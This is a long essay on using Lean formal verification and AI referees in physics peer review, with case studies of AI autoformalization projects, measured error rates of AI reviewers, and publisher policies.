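Autoformalization misses whatever the translation leaves out or changes. An error in an appendix that nobody formalized goes undetected, and if the AI states a weaker theorem than the paper's, Lean will accept a proof of the weaker one. Lean also cannot test whether a physical assumption is justified. An AI referee might question one, for example by asking why the averages in von Neumann's proof have to add up in a hidden state, or why the Majorana paper included only four devices. But an AI referee can overlook a missing argument, so a report with no objections does not show that a paper is correct.

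Both methods can also report errors that do not exist. If an AI forgets to exclude zero when it formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, it can refute the formal statement even though the real theorem is true. More often, the AI will probably fail to finish a proof. The theorem may be false, but the library may also lack a result that the proof needs, or the AI may not have found the right idea. A failed proof is a reason to look more closely, but a counterexample like the one in the Bath work is much better evidence of an error.

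False alarms from an AI referee are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 papers have a false main theorem, and an AI referee flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound papers. It would flag 27 papers correctly and about 49 wrongly, so almost two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. Requiring the AI to support each warning with a counterexample that Lean or a person could check should eliminate most of the 49 false alarms.

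### How much faster formalization has become

People wrote all of the Lean code for the Bath preprint. When Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor started using AI to formalize their own papers, around the time the preprint came out, they needed special workflows. In their guide of 20 November, Liehr and colleagues write that such workflows are now largely unnecessary. They offer a basic set of prompts for formalizing any mathematics paper under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and its own contents.

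The best-known example of the change is sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal spheres together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016 and, with collaborators, for 24 dimensions soon afterwards. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, later began formalizing the eight-dimensional proof. Their team split the work into small tasks and posted them online for volunteers to claim. Then the start-up Math, Inc. tried its AI system, Gauss, on the proof, and Gauss finished the formalization. "It was our project," Hariharan says in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. The team had planned to leave part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis.

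According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), Gauss took five days to complete the eight-dimensional case and two weeks for the much larger 24-dimensional one. The five days are a little misleading, because the human team had already prepared a detailed plan and part of the code. The two weeks are more impressive. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that for 24 dimensions Gauss received only the paper, which it turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. (EPFL puts the figure at over 200,000.)

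By October, AI systems were working on a much larger scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents at a time to formalize the classification of finite simple groups.

| Proof | Who wrote the code | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | People, then AI | Not stated | About two years, then five days |
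| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | AI | 120,000 or more | Two weeks |
| Classification of finite simple groups | AI, directed by people | 43.1 million | 24 days |

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

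Nobody will read most of this code. The original proof of the classification runs to roughly 15,000 pages, so Axiom's version has nearly 3,000 lines of Lean for each page. Leaving the code unread hardly matters for a theorem that mathematicians can state in terms they already agree on, but it matters more in physics, where much of the difficulty is in the definitions.

Physics projects have been smaller, but they can be very cheap. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) describes one in which a single physics expert, working with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced formal versions of 200 physics statements and their proofs within a month. It cost about $50, or 25 cents per statement, presumably excluding the expert's salary.

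### A quantum mechanics textbook in Lean

In December, Koppens (2026) announced what is probably the most ambitious attempt in physics so far, in *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations*. An AI system translated most of a standard textbook, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang, into Lean. It started with the text of the book, a library of mathematics and the postulates of quantum mechanics. AI agents then planned the new library, wrote the code, reviewed it and fixed the problems the review found. They coordinated through knowledge graphs, networks of linked items that they updated as they worked.

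The system formalized 505 of the 509 items within its scope, and no one intervened in the content of any item. The scope was narrower than the book. *AxQM*, a set of test problems that Koppens and three colleagues had published in September, apparently comes from the same library, since it also reports 505 formalized items. *AxQM* extracted 687 items from the book and excluded essay prompts, graph plotting, numerical calculations, intuitive arguments and research problems. It also excluded systems that need infinitely many dimensions, such as a particle that can be anywhere along a line. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, needs only two dimensions, and Mathlib covers the mathematics of such systems well.

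Some of the 505 items are one-line identities, but others are hard. One exercise asks for a proof that every quantum channel leaves at least one state unchanged. (A channel E is any physically possible way for a quantum state to change, for example through noise.) The book points students to Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which Mathlib does not contain, so the library's proof uses averages instead. Start with any state ρ and let A be the average of the first N states in the sequence ρ, E(ρ), E(E(ρ)) and so on. Applying the channel moves every state one place along the sequence. When A is subtracted from the result, everything cancels except the two ends:

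E(A) − A = (Eᴺ(ρ) − ρ)/N

Here Eᴺ(ρ) is the state after N applications of the channel. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. The set of quantum states is compact, so some of these averages approach a limit, and the channel leaves that limit unchanged. This fully solves the exercise, but it does not test whether the book's suggested method works.

The system also corrected 24 errors in the textbook, which students have used for a quarter of a century. If each error was in a different item, about one item in 21 had an error. The count may include misprints and missing conditions, so the errors are not necessarily all false theorems.

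Koppens describes the library as the first in physics with a formally enforced layer that separates the postulates from the mathematics. For example, if a qubit's two amplitudes are both 1/√2, squaring either one gives ½ by arithmetic alone. The claim that ½ is the probability of a certain measurement result is physics and depends on the postulate about measurement. This separation lets a reader see which results depend on which postulates.

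A separate layer should also make it harder for an AI to build the answer into a definition. In an example from *AxQM*, the task is to prove that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance of ½at² in time t. An AI could define "distance traveled" as ½at² and then prove that the two are equal without using any physics. A proper version would define the particle's position as a function of time, assume that its second derivative is a, and derive the formula.

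An AI can also put the answer in the assumptions. The same authors found an example in another group's set of problems. The problem was to show what an algorithm called phase estimation does to a combination of two quantum states. The formal version assumed what the algorithm does to each state separately and never built the circuit, so all that remained was to prove that the results add up. A layer of postulates would not necessarily prevent this.

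Jacob Taylor of Axiomatic AI, the company that Koppens co-founded, checked whether the formal statements of the September problems were faithful to the book, and three people outside the author list also inspected the code. The authors removed some items for quality but do not give a rate of unfaithful statements, and they invite other physicists to look for more of them. They also note that the items share most of their definitions. For the typical item, 84% of the definitions and lemmas it depends on are also used by at least one other item. A wrong definition of one of the Pauli matrices, which represent basic operations on a qubit, would have had to go unnoticed in the proofs of more than a hundred items. This reuse is good evidence that the basic definitions are correct, but much weaker evidence for a definition that only one exercise uses.

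The December system also relied on more human judgment than the word "autonomous" suggests, at least if it used the same foundations. *AxQM* credits Weichen Winston Yin with the foundational library and Koppens with its prototype. This doesn't diminish the achievement much, since physicists would want people to choose the foundations anyway.

After finishing the book, the system used the same library to formalize three research papers and 28 landmark theorems. Koppens thinks it could handle any field of physics that has a core of formal postulates. That may be true, but many fields have no such core, or their most doubtful steps come before the formal part. The standard theory of superconductivity, for example, assumes that electrons effectively attract each other and then restricts the problem to a simplified family of states. Mathematicians can derive the rest rigorously, but physicists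 have only partly justified the simplification.

### Formalizing research papers

Most other attempts to autoformalize physics papers have also been in quantum information. In February, Ren, Li and Qi presented *MerLean* (2026), a system that translated three papers on quantum computation into more than 41,000 lines of Lean. It also translates the code back into ordinary mathematical language for physicists who do not know Lean. Li (2026) announced the system on the Lean users' forum, in a thread also titled *MerLean*. Within days, one user asked there whether anyone who knew both Lean and quantum computing had reviewed the code. Others objected to axioms that the AI had added. The developers agreed that human review was still necessary.

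*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents, with periodic human review, formalized a central theorem about chains of quantum particles. Physicists often describe such a chain by a set of matrices, and the amplitude of each configuration is the trace of a product of them. Replacing every matrix A with XAX⁻¹ leaves the amplitudes unchanged, because each X⁻¹ cancels the X next to it. The theorem is roughly the converse. Under suitable conditions, two sets of matrices that describe the same states for every chain length must be related in this way, apart from a phase.

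The largest collection of whole papers comes from mathematics. *Paper2Lean* (2026) covers 20 optimization papers in 110,910 lines, including corrections by experts. So even in mathematics, where papers state their theorems explicitly, the developers did not release the AI's output uncorrected.

Some physicists now have AI formalize their results before anyone reviews them. *Robust Passive Quantum Memory in Three Dimensions, Part I* (2026) concerns materials that could protect quantum information without constant error correction. The author set the direction and overall strategy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did most of the detailed reasoning. The author stated two main conclusions in a short Lean file based on minimal definitions and used the comparator tool to confirm that the code proves them.

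The paper is clear that the Lean statements cover only the existence of something with the required properties. It also says that the code leaves out background results and corollaries, and that in places the code takes a more direct route than the text or treats a special case. A referee therefore still has to decide whether the short file expresses the physical claim, and read any part of the printed argument that others will want to build on, but would at least know where to focus limited time.

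About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. Xena reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalization catches such errors, because three papers chosen at random would all lack code about one time in six.

### How accurate are AI referees?

Early in 2026, Google described how Lisa Carbone, a Rutgers mathematician whose work is relevant to high-energy physics, used its model Gemini Deep Think to review a technical mathematics paper. The model found a subtle logical flaw that human referees had missed. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that a research system built on Deep Think caught an error in cryptography that experts had overlooked. These cases show that AI can find errors that referees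 miss, but not how often it does so or how many false alarms a referee would have to read through.

The measured rates come mostly from outside physics. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83% of the errors that their AI checker reported in machine learning papers, but the checker caught only 60% of the errors they planted. Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five errors that AI flagged in a few dozen mathematics papers, but with only five cases, the true rate of correct flags could be as low as 48%. The flags were at least specific enough to check. For example, in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, ChatGPT identified the faulty proof and explained that the proof misdescribed the kernels of certain maps.

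King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI referees. They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors considered unusually good, and the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were written by AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. None of these studies tested AI on physics derivations, and a review that is better overall can still contain a false objection.

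Physicists have less evidence to go on. Tobias Osborne presented a system at JuliaCon (2026), a programming conference, in which AI agents extract the mathematical claims from a quantum physics preprint and write code to test each one numerically. In Osborne's experience, it finds small sign errors and gaps in every paper. Numerical tests are good at catching wrong signs. For example, the squared distance between two Higgs doublets is K₀ − K₁. If a paper had K₀ + K₁ instead, two equal doublets of length 1 would give 4 instead of 0. But the 2006 theorem would probably have passed a numerical test, because randomly chosen potentials are never marginal.

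Nobody filtered the results of the audit that claimed 872 major errors in astrophysics. Durrett writes that many of the alleged errors were the AI's own and that human experts could spot them quickly. Even at ten minutes each, checking all 872 would take an astrophysicist more than three and a half weeks of full-time work.

Authors can filter the warnings more easily than referees can, because they know their own papers. Google researchers have built a tool that authors can use to check their drafts. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes a trial in which people submitting to a leading computer science conference could use it. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues in mathematics now run their drafts through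 an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

Gehrunger's figures suggest that the habit may already be having an effect. They come from an AI search for counterexamples in mathematics preprints:

| Result of the search | 656 papers before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Literal gap, but clear intent | 28% | 22% |
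| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1% |

The last row amounts to 39 papers in the older group and two in the newer one. The drop is larger than chance would usually produce, though the two groups may differ in other ways, such as their mix of subjects. The drop may also exaggerate the improvement. If authors and auditors use similar models, the authors will remove the errors those models can find, and the audit will miss most of what is left.

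### Why fast formalization needs a library

In his November slides, Tooby-Smith distinguishes "fast and furious" formalizations from standard libraries. A fast formalization is meant to show that a result is correct, or to discover a new one, as quickly as possible. A standard library is a readable collection of connected results that people have reviewed and can build on. He compares a fast formalization to a little path through a forest, quick to make but hard for others to follow, and a library to a road. He thinks physics needs both, and that without a library, fast formalizations are trusted less, duplicate one another and become incompatible.

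The quantum mechanics project has already run into incompatibility. Its authors needed an inner product for systems of several qubits. In Mathlib's general definition of a multilinear map, multiplying any input by the imaginary unit i multiplies the result by i, but in a complex inner product, multiplying one of the two inputs by i has to multiply the result by −i. The authors edited 24 of Mathlib's files to extend the definition, so their library runs on a modified copy of Mathlib. Anyone who wants to use it with Physlib has to reconcile the two. The authors have offered the change to Mathlib, and reviewers were still considering it in September.

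Speed also makes it harder to trust definitions. Krippendorf and colleagues, including Tooby-Smith, write that people can trust a definition because someone other than its author has reviewed it, or because many later results use it successfully. AI can produce code so quickly that almost nobody reviews it, and there is little pressure to read a proof that arrives quickly. But AI can help people trust a definition through use, because it is good at writing tests that would fail if the definition were wrong. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is still noticeably weaker at choosing definitions and organizing libraries than at writing proofs.

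That weakness may not last. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom built it as a single reusable library of 16 million lines, with tags linking each piece of code to the original text. So a fast formalization can also be a library, at least when it follows a text that mathematicians have spent two decades organizing. But few physics texts are organized as chains of definitions and theorems, so someone has to work out what to formalize before an AI can start.

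Somebody also has to review the result. Physlib had 78 proposed additions waiting in November, about two weeks' worth at the current rate. Mathlib's supporters have set up an organization that pays people to help with reviews, but Physlib has no equivalent. Krippendorf and colleagues add that formalizers used to earn recognition mainly for new results, which AI now makes easy to produce, while reviewing and maintenance still take most of their time and earn them little credit.

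## How could formal verification be used in peer review?

A journal that accepts Lean code still needs referees, because only part of their work concerns whether the derivations are correct. For the 2006 paper on Higgs potentials, the work would divide like this:

| Task | Could Lean do it? | Example from the 2006 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of derivations | Yes, for the parts that someone has formalized | Does condition C guarantee stability? |
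| Sense of the assumptions | No, but authors have to write down the mathematical ones | Is it reasonable to treat the Higgs fields classically? |
| Novelty | No | Had anyone already published a complete stability test? |
| Importance | No | Do physicists need to know about marginal potentials? |
| Agreement with data | No | Are the predicted Higgs masses compatible with experiments? |
| Clarity | No | Could a reader apply the theorem to another model? |

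Lean can do only one of the six jobs, but it is probably the most tedious one.

### The 2006 paper, submitted today

Suppose that Maniatis and colleagues submitted their paper today, with Lean code. They could import the doublets, the potential and the definition of stability from Physlib. The referee would read those definitions and then the formal statement of the main claim. With the names that Tooby-Smith uses in the Bath code, the claim about condition C would look roughly like this:

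```
theorem stable_iff_conditionC (P : PotentialParameters) :
    PotentialIsStable P ↔
      ∀ k : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3), ‖k‖ ^ 2 ≤ 1 →
        0 < quarticTermReduced P k ∨
        (quarticTermReduced P k = 0 ∧
          0 ≤ massTermReduced P k)
```

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The two long names stand for J₄ and J₂. A referee could compare these lines with the printed condition in a few minutes and let the kernel check the proof.

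But the authors could not have finished the proof, because some marginal potentials that satisfy condition C have no lower bound. They would have got stuck before submitting the paper.

An author in a hurry could still produce a file that compiles without proving the intended result. A placeholder or an extra axiom would show up in Lean's list of axioms, but a changed definition of stability would not. If the definition put "for every k" before "there is a c", the theorem would be true, and only a referee who read the definition carefully would notice the change. Authors therefore have a good reason to take definitions from a shared library instead of writing their own.

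The honest way out would be to leave the marginal case open, as the corrected theorem does.

### What three referees did with Lean code

Few referees in the physical sciences have ever received Lean code, but *Digital Discovery* has published the reports of three who did. They reviewed *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, a paper on adsorption by Maxwell Bobbin and colleagues that the journal received in April 2023. The paper's review history includes the reports and the replies to them.

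One referee, Rose Bohrer, joined specifically to review the proofs. Bohrer tried several times to load them and got errors each time. On one attempt, Lean did not recognize a command in the code, which suggests that Bohrer's version of the library differed from the authors'. Bohrer asked for installation steps, the exact versions of the code and everything it relied on, the commands to run, and a description of what a successful check looks like. The authors rewrote their instructions and had a third party test the installation, and Bohrer could then reproduce the results easily.

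Before the code ran, Bohrer suspected that only the instructions were wrong, because the proofs "look like Lean proofs". The guess was right, but a proof checker is supposed to make it unnecessary to trust proofs by their appearance.

The other two referees mostly judged things that Lean cannot. One thought the examples were too simple for such a powerful tool and at first recommended against publication, noting that a few formulas already contained all the physics and chemistry. This referee later noticed that the text called a set "nonempty" where the authors meant that it had at least two elements. The other had been upset to learn that Lean sets an undefined derivative to zero, and wanted the paper itself to explain the convention.

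Bohrer claimed expertise in theorem proving but not in chemistry. The referee who had first recommended rejection could not advise on chemistry journals, and the other had not thought much about surface chemistry for a while. Possibly none of them could have judged how well the theories describe real surfaces. When one author described the proof for the Brunauer–Emmett–Teller (BET) theory to an experimentalist in the field, the experimentalist objected that BET isn't accurate.

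The Lean code did not prevent an error in the printed derivation either, where one equation had S instead of S₀. The authors and all three referees missed it, and a reader of the arXiv preprint pointed it out. The authors comment that Lean catches such typos immediately, but it checks only the code, not the PDF.

The journal received the final version in November, more than six months after the first. The code evidently did not speed up this review, though a paper that introduces Lean to chemists is a poor test of whether code can speed up review.

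### What would it cost authors?

In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, the mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argues that authors should include formal proofs in their original papers, because they already understand the argument and anyone who formalizes it later has to learn it first. Bernstein wrote formal proofs for four papers, spending a few weeks on each. The rest of the work on the four took about a year, so if "a few" means three, the formal proofs added a little under a quarter to that time. For two other papers, the libraries lacked the necessary background, and Bernstein estimates that supplying it would take a few months each.

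Those figures date from May 2025, and AI has since made the work much faster. The author's remaining task is to check that the formal statements are right. Taylor found about ten hours of classes enough to prepare for this, despite having been "likely the *worst* student in the class". More than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's field have now verified their papers. A physicist refereeing such a paper would probably also need about ten hours of training.

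### Should journals ask for code?

The mildest rule would make code optional and give a badge to papers whose code passes. Authors would bear the burden, mostly in extra time. In return, they could hope for quicker refereeing and "the confidence that no embarrassing error would be found", benefits that Alan Bundy described in 2011 in a passage that Bernstein quotes.

There is little evidence so far that formal verification speeds up refereeing. Thomas Bloom had a Lean-checked proof of a 2021 theorem before he received a referee's report on it, but Bernstein points out that this is not the same as saving the referee time.

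Careless authors would not volunteer for a badge, but referees who spend less time on papers with a badge would have more time for the others. A badge could also mislead readers if the code covers only a minor lemma, as the code for some of OpenAI's papers does. Journals could prevent this by printing the formal statement next to the theorem it covers.

A stricter journal could require code from anyone who states a theorem. Authors would again do the work, with publication as their incentive. The burden would be very uneven, because a condensed matter physicist might need months to formalize background that a particle theorist can import. Editors could soften the rule by letting authors assume known results, as long as they list them. Authors might avoid the rule by calling a theorem a "criterion", so the rule would have to apply to any exact mathematical claim.

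Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experienced formalizers, fear that a rush to formalize everything will produce libraries that nobody uses and discourage good research. They write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." When the sphere-packing team tried to clean up the AI-written code for eight dimensions, they found it easier to throw the code away and do the work properly.

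This is a good argument about libraries but a weaker one about refereeing. Nobody seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorem, so another proof of it added little. For a new result, even ugly code is evidence that the theorem is true, and Avigad and colleagues accept that this mattered for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A journal could treat the code as a certificate and not expect anyone to build on it. Still, requiring code seems premature for physics while the libraries are so uneven.

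Some mathematicians would require formal proofs only for mathematics written by AI, so that plausible but wrong papers do not overwhelm referees. One user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* worried that this would be a double standard, but then began to reconsider. A double standard may be defensible, since AI can write papers much faster than people can referee them. But a journal would have to trust authors to admit that AI wrote their paper.

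### Who should run the check?

If every referee has to install Lean, many will run into Bohrer's problems. A journal could instead run the code itself and pay for the computers and staff. This should be cheap for a project as small as the Bath one, but the journal would need to run the code safely. The Xena post describes running Anthropic's code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all of one's files.

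A third party could also do the checking, as a registry announced by the mathematician Terence Tao in *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) already does for mathematics. Authors submit a short file with the formal statement, a proof of any length, and a description of the result in ordinary language. The comparator tool confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement, and a language model judges whether the description matches it. According to Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, the registry works from fixed versions of the files and publishes the exact statement and the libraries it uses. This covers much of what Bohrer had to ask for. Authors get a public record that their proof passed without having to persuade a referee to install anything.

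The main objection is that a language model may miss a subtle mismatch between the description and the formal statement. Tao stresses that the checks fall well short of human peer review. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a Lean expert has to confirm the statement of any theorem that Mathlib does not already state, which would include nearly every new claim in physics. A journal could solve this by asking one person who knows Lean to read the short file and physicists to judge the rest, much as *Digital Discovery* did.

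Journals could also leave the checking until after publication, as happened with the 2006 paper. Volunteers, grant-funded researchers or companies would then have to do it. For example, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is an experimental collection of papers formalized by AI that shows the original statements and the Lean versions side by side. The company warns that people still need to verify that the two match.

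The original authors have little incentive to help with such checks, and the people who do them may get little credit. Bernstein writes that some mathematicians regard a later paper with a formal proof as rote work. The journal *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* was founded in 2024 partly in response to this. According to CNRS, formalizers often had to publish in conference proceedings, which count for less in mathematics than journal articles. The journal is free for authors and readers, according to its *Publishing policies*.

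The stronger objection to checking papers after publication is that other people may already have built on an error. But papers already in print can only be checked this way, and checkers can start with the results that others rely on most.

### A paper in layers

A paper can pass a formal check and still be hard to read. Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, write that AI-generated proofs can be painful to read because the reader has no sense of the motivation, even though every step is correct. They propose texts in several layers, from a rough idea to a fully detailed proof, and have built a prototype for the Weil conjectures, a set of results in algebraic geometry.

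If the 2006 paper had been written in layers, one layer would have had to combine the lower bounds for the separate directions into a single bound. A referee who looked for that layer would have found that it was missing, whether or not they used Lean.

Dong and colleagues also explain why authors seldom write the upper layers. Analogies and slogans are easy to get wrong, and most authors would rather leave them out than publish something that might be false. Links to a checked proof would reduce that risk, because readers could see exactly what a slogan stands for.

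### What publishers allow now

No major physics publisher appears to have a rule on formal proofs yet, but several have rules on AI in refereeing. In *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), IOP Publishing did not allow AI in refereeing, saying that generative models could not meet the required ethical, legal and scholarly standards. Its guidance for reviewers, *Generative AI (including ChatGPT)*, now covers both acceptable and unacceptable uses. IOP accepts that AI can make reports clearer and help people write in a foreign language, but warns that it can invent content and that uploading a manuscript may expose sensitive data. In *Ethics for reviewers*, IOP still expects referees to do the reviewing themselves.

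Physicists disagree about the use of AI in peer review. In an IOP survey of reviewers, 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on peer review and 37% a negative one (summarized in Digital Scholarship's *Reviewers Increasingly Divided on the Use of Generative AI in Peer Review*, 2025). Nearly a third had used AI tools to support their own reviews, but 57% would be unhappy if a referee used AI to write a report on a paper they had co-authored.

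The American Physical Society (APS), which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, loosened its AI rules on 17 June 2026, according to Academic Jobs. Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* reports that authors and referees may now use AI for tasks including data analysis and scientific reasoning. They must disclose the tool and version they used, what it did and the instructions they gave it. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) insists that people remain responsible. Its *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* requires referees to read the whole paper carefully and be able to justify their recommendation.

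Mathematics has journals devoted to formal proofs, and they also have rules on AI. Formalized Mathematics' *Editorial policy* allows only humans as authors. It also requires authors who find a significant error in their published work to tell the editor promptly and help correct or retract the work.

A referee who runs an author's Lean code on a laptop avoids the publishers' main worries about AI, because the manuscript stays confidential and the verdict does not depend on a language model's judgment. Uploading an unpublished paper to an AI system to have it formalized does raise those worries, which is another reason to leave the formalizing to authors.

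### Could open preprints do the job instead?

Physicists can already get more people to check a paper, with less effort, by posting it online before a journal accepts it. A cosmology paper that *Nature* published in 2026 is a good example of why this is worth doing. Its authors analyzed 47 million galaxies and quasars and claimed that the largest structures in the universe stretch for billions of light-years and tend to line up in certain directions. If true, this would contradict a basic principle of cosmology.

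Till Sawala, a cosmologist at the University of Helsinki, suspected a mistake as soon as he heard the news and posted a rebuttal within about two weeks. According to Scientific American's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake*, he argues that the authors used the luminosity distance, which astronomers infer from how bright an object looks, when they needed the comoving distance, which allows for the expansion of the universe. In the standard model of cosmology, the luminosity distance is larger by a factor of 1 + z, where z measures how much the expansion has stretched the object's light. At z = 1, confusing the two would make a structure look twice as wide and about 3.4 times as long along the line of sight. Sawala also found that the authors had not scaled the distances for the expansion rate. After he corrected both problems, the data fitted the usual picture.

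One of the authors, Francesco Sylos Labini, objects that Sawala's analysis tests how patchy the structures are but not which way they point. Sawala replies that the mistakes matter in either case.

Sawala doubts he would have caught the mistake as one of the paper's two referees, because a referee is usually an expert in only some parts of a paper. But he thinks somebody would have caught it if the authors had posted the paper on arXiv first. Journals like *Nature* often keep striking results secret until shortly before publication, and Sawala thinks this benefits the journal more than the science.

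Formal verification would probably not have caught the mistake, which was in the data analysis. A proof assistant could have caught it only if someone had written that analysis with the two distances as separate types that a program cannot mix.

Open scrutiny also worked for the typo in the adsorption paper, but it failed for the 2006 paper, which had been on arXiv since May of that year. Experts who suspect a mistake will examine a claim that would overturn cosmology, but the people drawn to a plausible theorem about Higgs potentials want to use it. Lean checks a proof equally thoroughly whether or not the result is surprising.
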